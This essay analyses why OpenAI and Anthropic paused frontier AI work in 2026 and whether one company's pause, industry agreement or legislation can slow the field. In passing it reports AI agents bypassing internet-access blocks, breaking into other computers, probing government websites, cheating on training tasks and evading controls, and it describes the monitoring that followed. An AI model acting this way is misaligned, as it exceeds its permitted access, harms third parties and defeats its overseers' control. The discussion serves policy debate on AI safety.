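OpenAI paused more work in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an agent that got around a block on internet access. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

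| Company and date | What it stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | Models were learning to cheat on tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
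| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra's possible hacking ability | Varied; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Its own models' break-ins | Several weeks for training; some environments were still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Agents that evaded controls | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
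| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | Precaution, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January |

Neither company stopped competing. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the training delay, and smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

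Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs rules that stop competitors from undercutting each other. All the steps in the table are pacing within a company. The companies gave up weeks of work but kept the power to decide how fast to build, so the pauses are at most a small exception to King's claim.

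### The promise Anthropic took back

In February, before any of these pauses, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The old version promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

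This was a sensible policy for a company that expected its rivals to carry on. But a promise to pause is most useful when the company has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic had exempted itself in that case. It later paused several times, so it still cared about safety, but it had kept the right to decide each time whether safety was worth what it would lose.

The later steps were similar. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei had not explained how he would find that out. Zvi added that Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept a promise to give outside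 evaluators the same access as employees, because they have trade secrets to protect.

### Which explanations have evidence

The best-supported explanation for the pauses is alarm at what the agents had done. OpenAI and Anthropic both named the break-ins as a reason for pausing in August, and their actions during the pauses are consistent with that. OpenAI cut risky work off from the internet and began monitoring its agents so closely that this used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests modelled on the July incident, while Astra never did. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

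These are the companies' own accounts, and a company whose software has broken into someone else's computers has a strong reason to look careful. But the alarm could have been real even if it was self-interested. Anthropic also worried that hackers, or its own models, might steal its technology. In the spring, months before the July disclosures, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. The move was voluntary, but it also served the company's own interest.

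There is less evidence that the companies feared the law, though they had grounds to. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July the US government had spent two months restricting frontier models, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. After the break-ins, lawmakers called for new measures, and a report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes an AI Kill Switch Act. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), but by then the August pauses were mostly over. No regulator is known to have demanded the pauses, though a company may act early to forestall a demand, as some Southern shopkeepers probably did in 1960.

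Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, which was too late to help the share sale. The shares rose 5 per cent that day, according to a CNBC report relayed by Actualno. They had been volatile all week, so we can't attribute the rise to the delay, but investors evidently did not panic. Investors might have wanted Anthropic to look responsible before it sold shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, suggested in September that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

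The best-documented case of staff pressure is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of concerns its own researchers raised. This looks more like persuasion than coercion, because nobody is known to have threatened to leave. Companies may still feel pressure from the labour market without a threat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

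There is almost no direct evidence that protest caused the pauses. The companies' posts on the August pauses do not mention it. That proves little, because companies seldom admit to yielding to protesters, but the timing also suggests that protest was not the cause. Hunger strikes in 2025 and a march in February 2026 led to no known pause, whereas the break-ins led to several within weeks. Anthropic did freeze its training environments in April, soon after marchers had gathered at its office, but it attributed the freeze to faulty training tasks and messy code. At most, protesters helped to make slowing down a familiar idea that executives could adopt for their own reasons.

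### What happens when one company slows down

When a store in Birmingham opened its lunch counter to Black customers, they could eat there whatever other stores did. The value of a pause in AI development, however, depends on what rivals do during it.

Suppose three companies would take 12, 14 and 20 months to build an AI system that can design its own successor. Protesters make the first company stop for six months, so it finishes after 18. The second still finishes after 14, so the protest delays the first such system by only two months. If the second company also stops for six months, the delay is six months.

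One company's pause therefore delays the first dangerous system by at most about that company's lead. The delay could be slightly longer if rivals had been copying the leader, or shorter if they hired its staff and took over its customers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, pressure on one American company can delay that system by a few months, and pressure on all of them by up to a year. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. A delay of more than a year would require China to slow down too or fall further behind.

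This limit does not apply to every kind of pause. If OpenAI keeps its agents from attacking other people's computers, those people are safer from OpenAI's agents even if Google does nothing. Protesters who want a company to behave more carefully can reasonably pressure only that company, but slowing the whole field requires its rivals to agree.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was thinking about rivals even during the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Google kept releasing models in the autumn, including four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a strong source. We don't know whether Google would have released fewer if Anthropic had not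 delayed.

If AI companies negotiated as a group, as Birmingham's merchants did, they would take a legal risk. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output under antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Felstead likewise argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

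### What the executives said

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was now helping to build better AI, and because he feared that a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July attack could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

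He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a deal with China. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. In November, he said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to help develop its successor, and asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. So he wanted a much longer wait if his rivals had to observe it too.

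Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace frontier development, promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects his reply and others. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. He recommended an industry-wide body to set standards and test models. In that reply he supported collective rules but did not say whether DeepMind would pause if everyone else did. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's delay of its own model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

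None of them promised the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei's September essay lists a full pause as the highest of four levels of agreement with China, which is closer to that promise than the others came. Yet in November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which puts him further from it than the others. Zvi wants him to say whether he would still think a pause undesirable if every relevant party took part, because the answer would tell us whether he could make that promise.

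David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies that feared superintelligence did not simply agree not to build it. The question is fair, since no law requires Anthropic to train its next model. But if Anthropic stopped alone, it might delay superintelligence by only a few months.

Other critics see a plan to hold back competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company turns a burden into an advantage by accepting it and asking the state to impose it on everyone. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller firms, which weakens the charge, though a small firm that grew would eventually face the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more simply that even if Amodei is sincere, he runs the company that is winning, so somebody else should set the pace. Niebuhr, who expected powerful people to mistake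 their own interest for the public's, would probably have agreed with Karpf.

### Whether governments are the better target

Amodei himself conceded in November that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. A government can bind companies that refuse to cooperate, permit agreements that antitrust law might forbid, and negotiate with other governments. If Anthropic and OpenAI mean what they say, a law would give them what they want but can't arrange on their own.

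The US government refused. Within days of the September essay, Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was worried about losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

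Countries also face the problem of yielding alone. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard stop racing, but having fewer chips does not. If the model is right, sharing evidence about the July attack with Beijing might do more for a joint pause than the export controls Amodei favours. But it is only a model, and a country without enough chips can't develop AI very quickly, regardless of what it fears.

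Checking an agreement would also be hard. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, which is a good reason to want them, but each government would have to let in the other's evaluators or trust the other's reports.

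American protesters nevertheless have more leverage over Congress than over a company, since they may not be its customers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a law. Trump may well resist it, but his administration already restricted access to frontier models in the summer of 2026, so it has the power to slow down and has chosen not to.

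Protesters who turn to Congress still have reason to press the companies, because companies can help or obstruct a law. Protesters could, for example, ask Altman to publicly support a particular bill and OpenAI's president to stop funding a group that campaigns against such bills. Neither man could refuse on the grounds that a Chinese company would do it instead.
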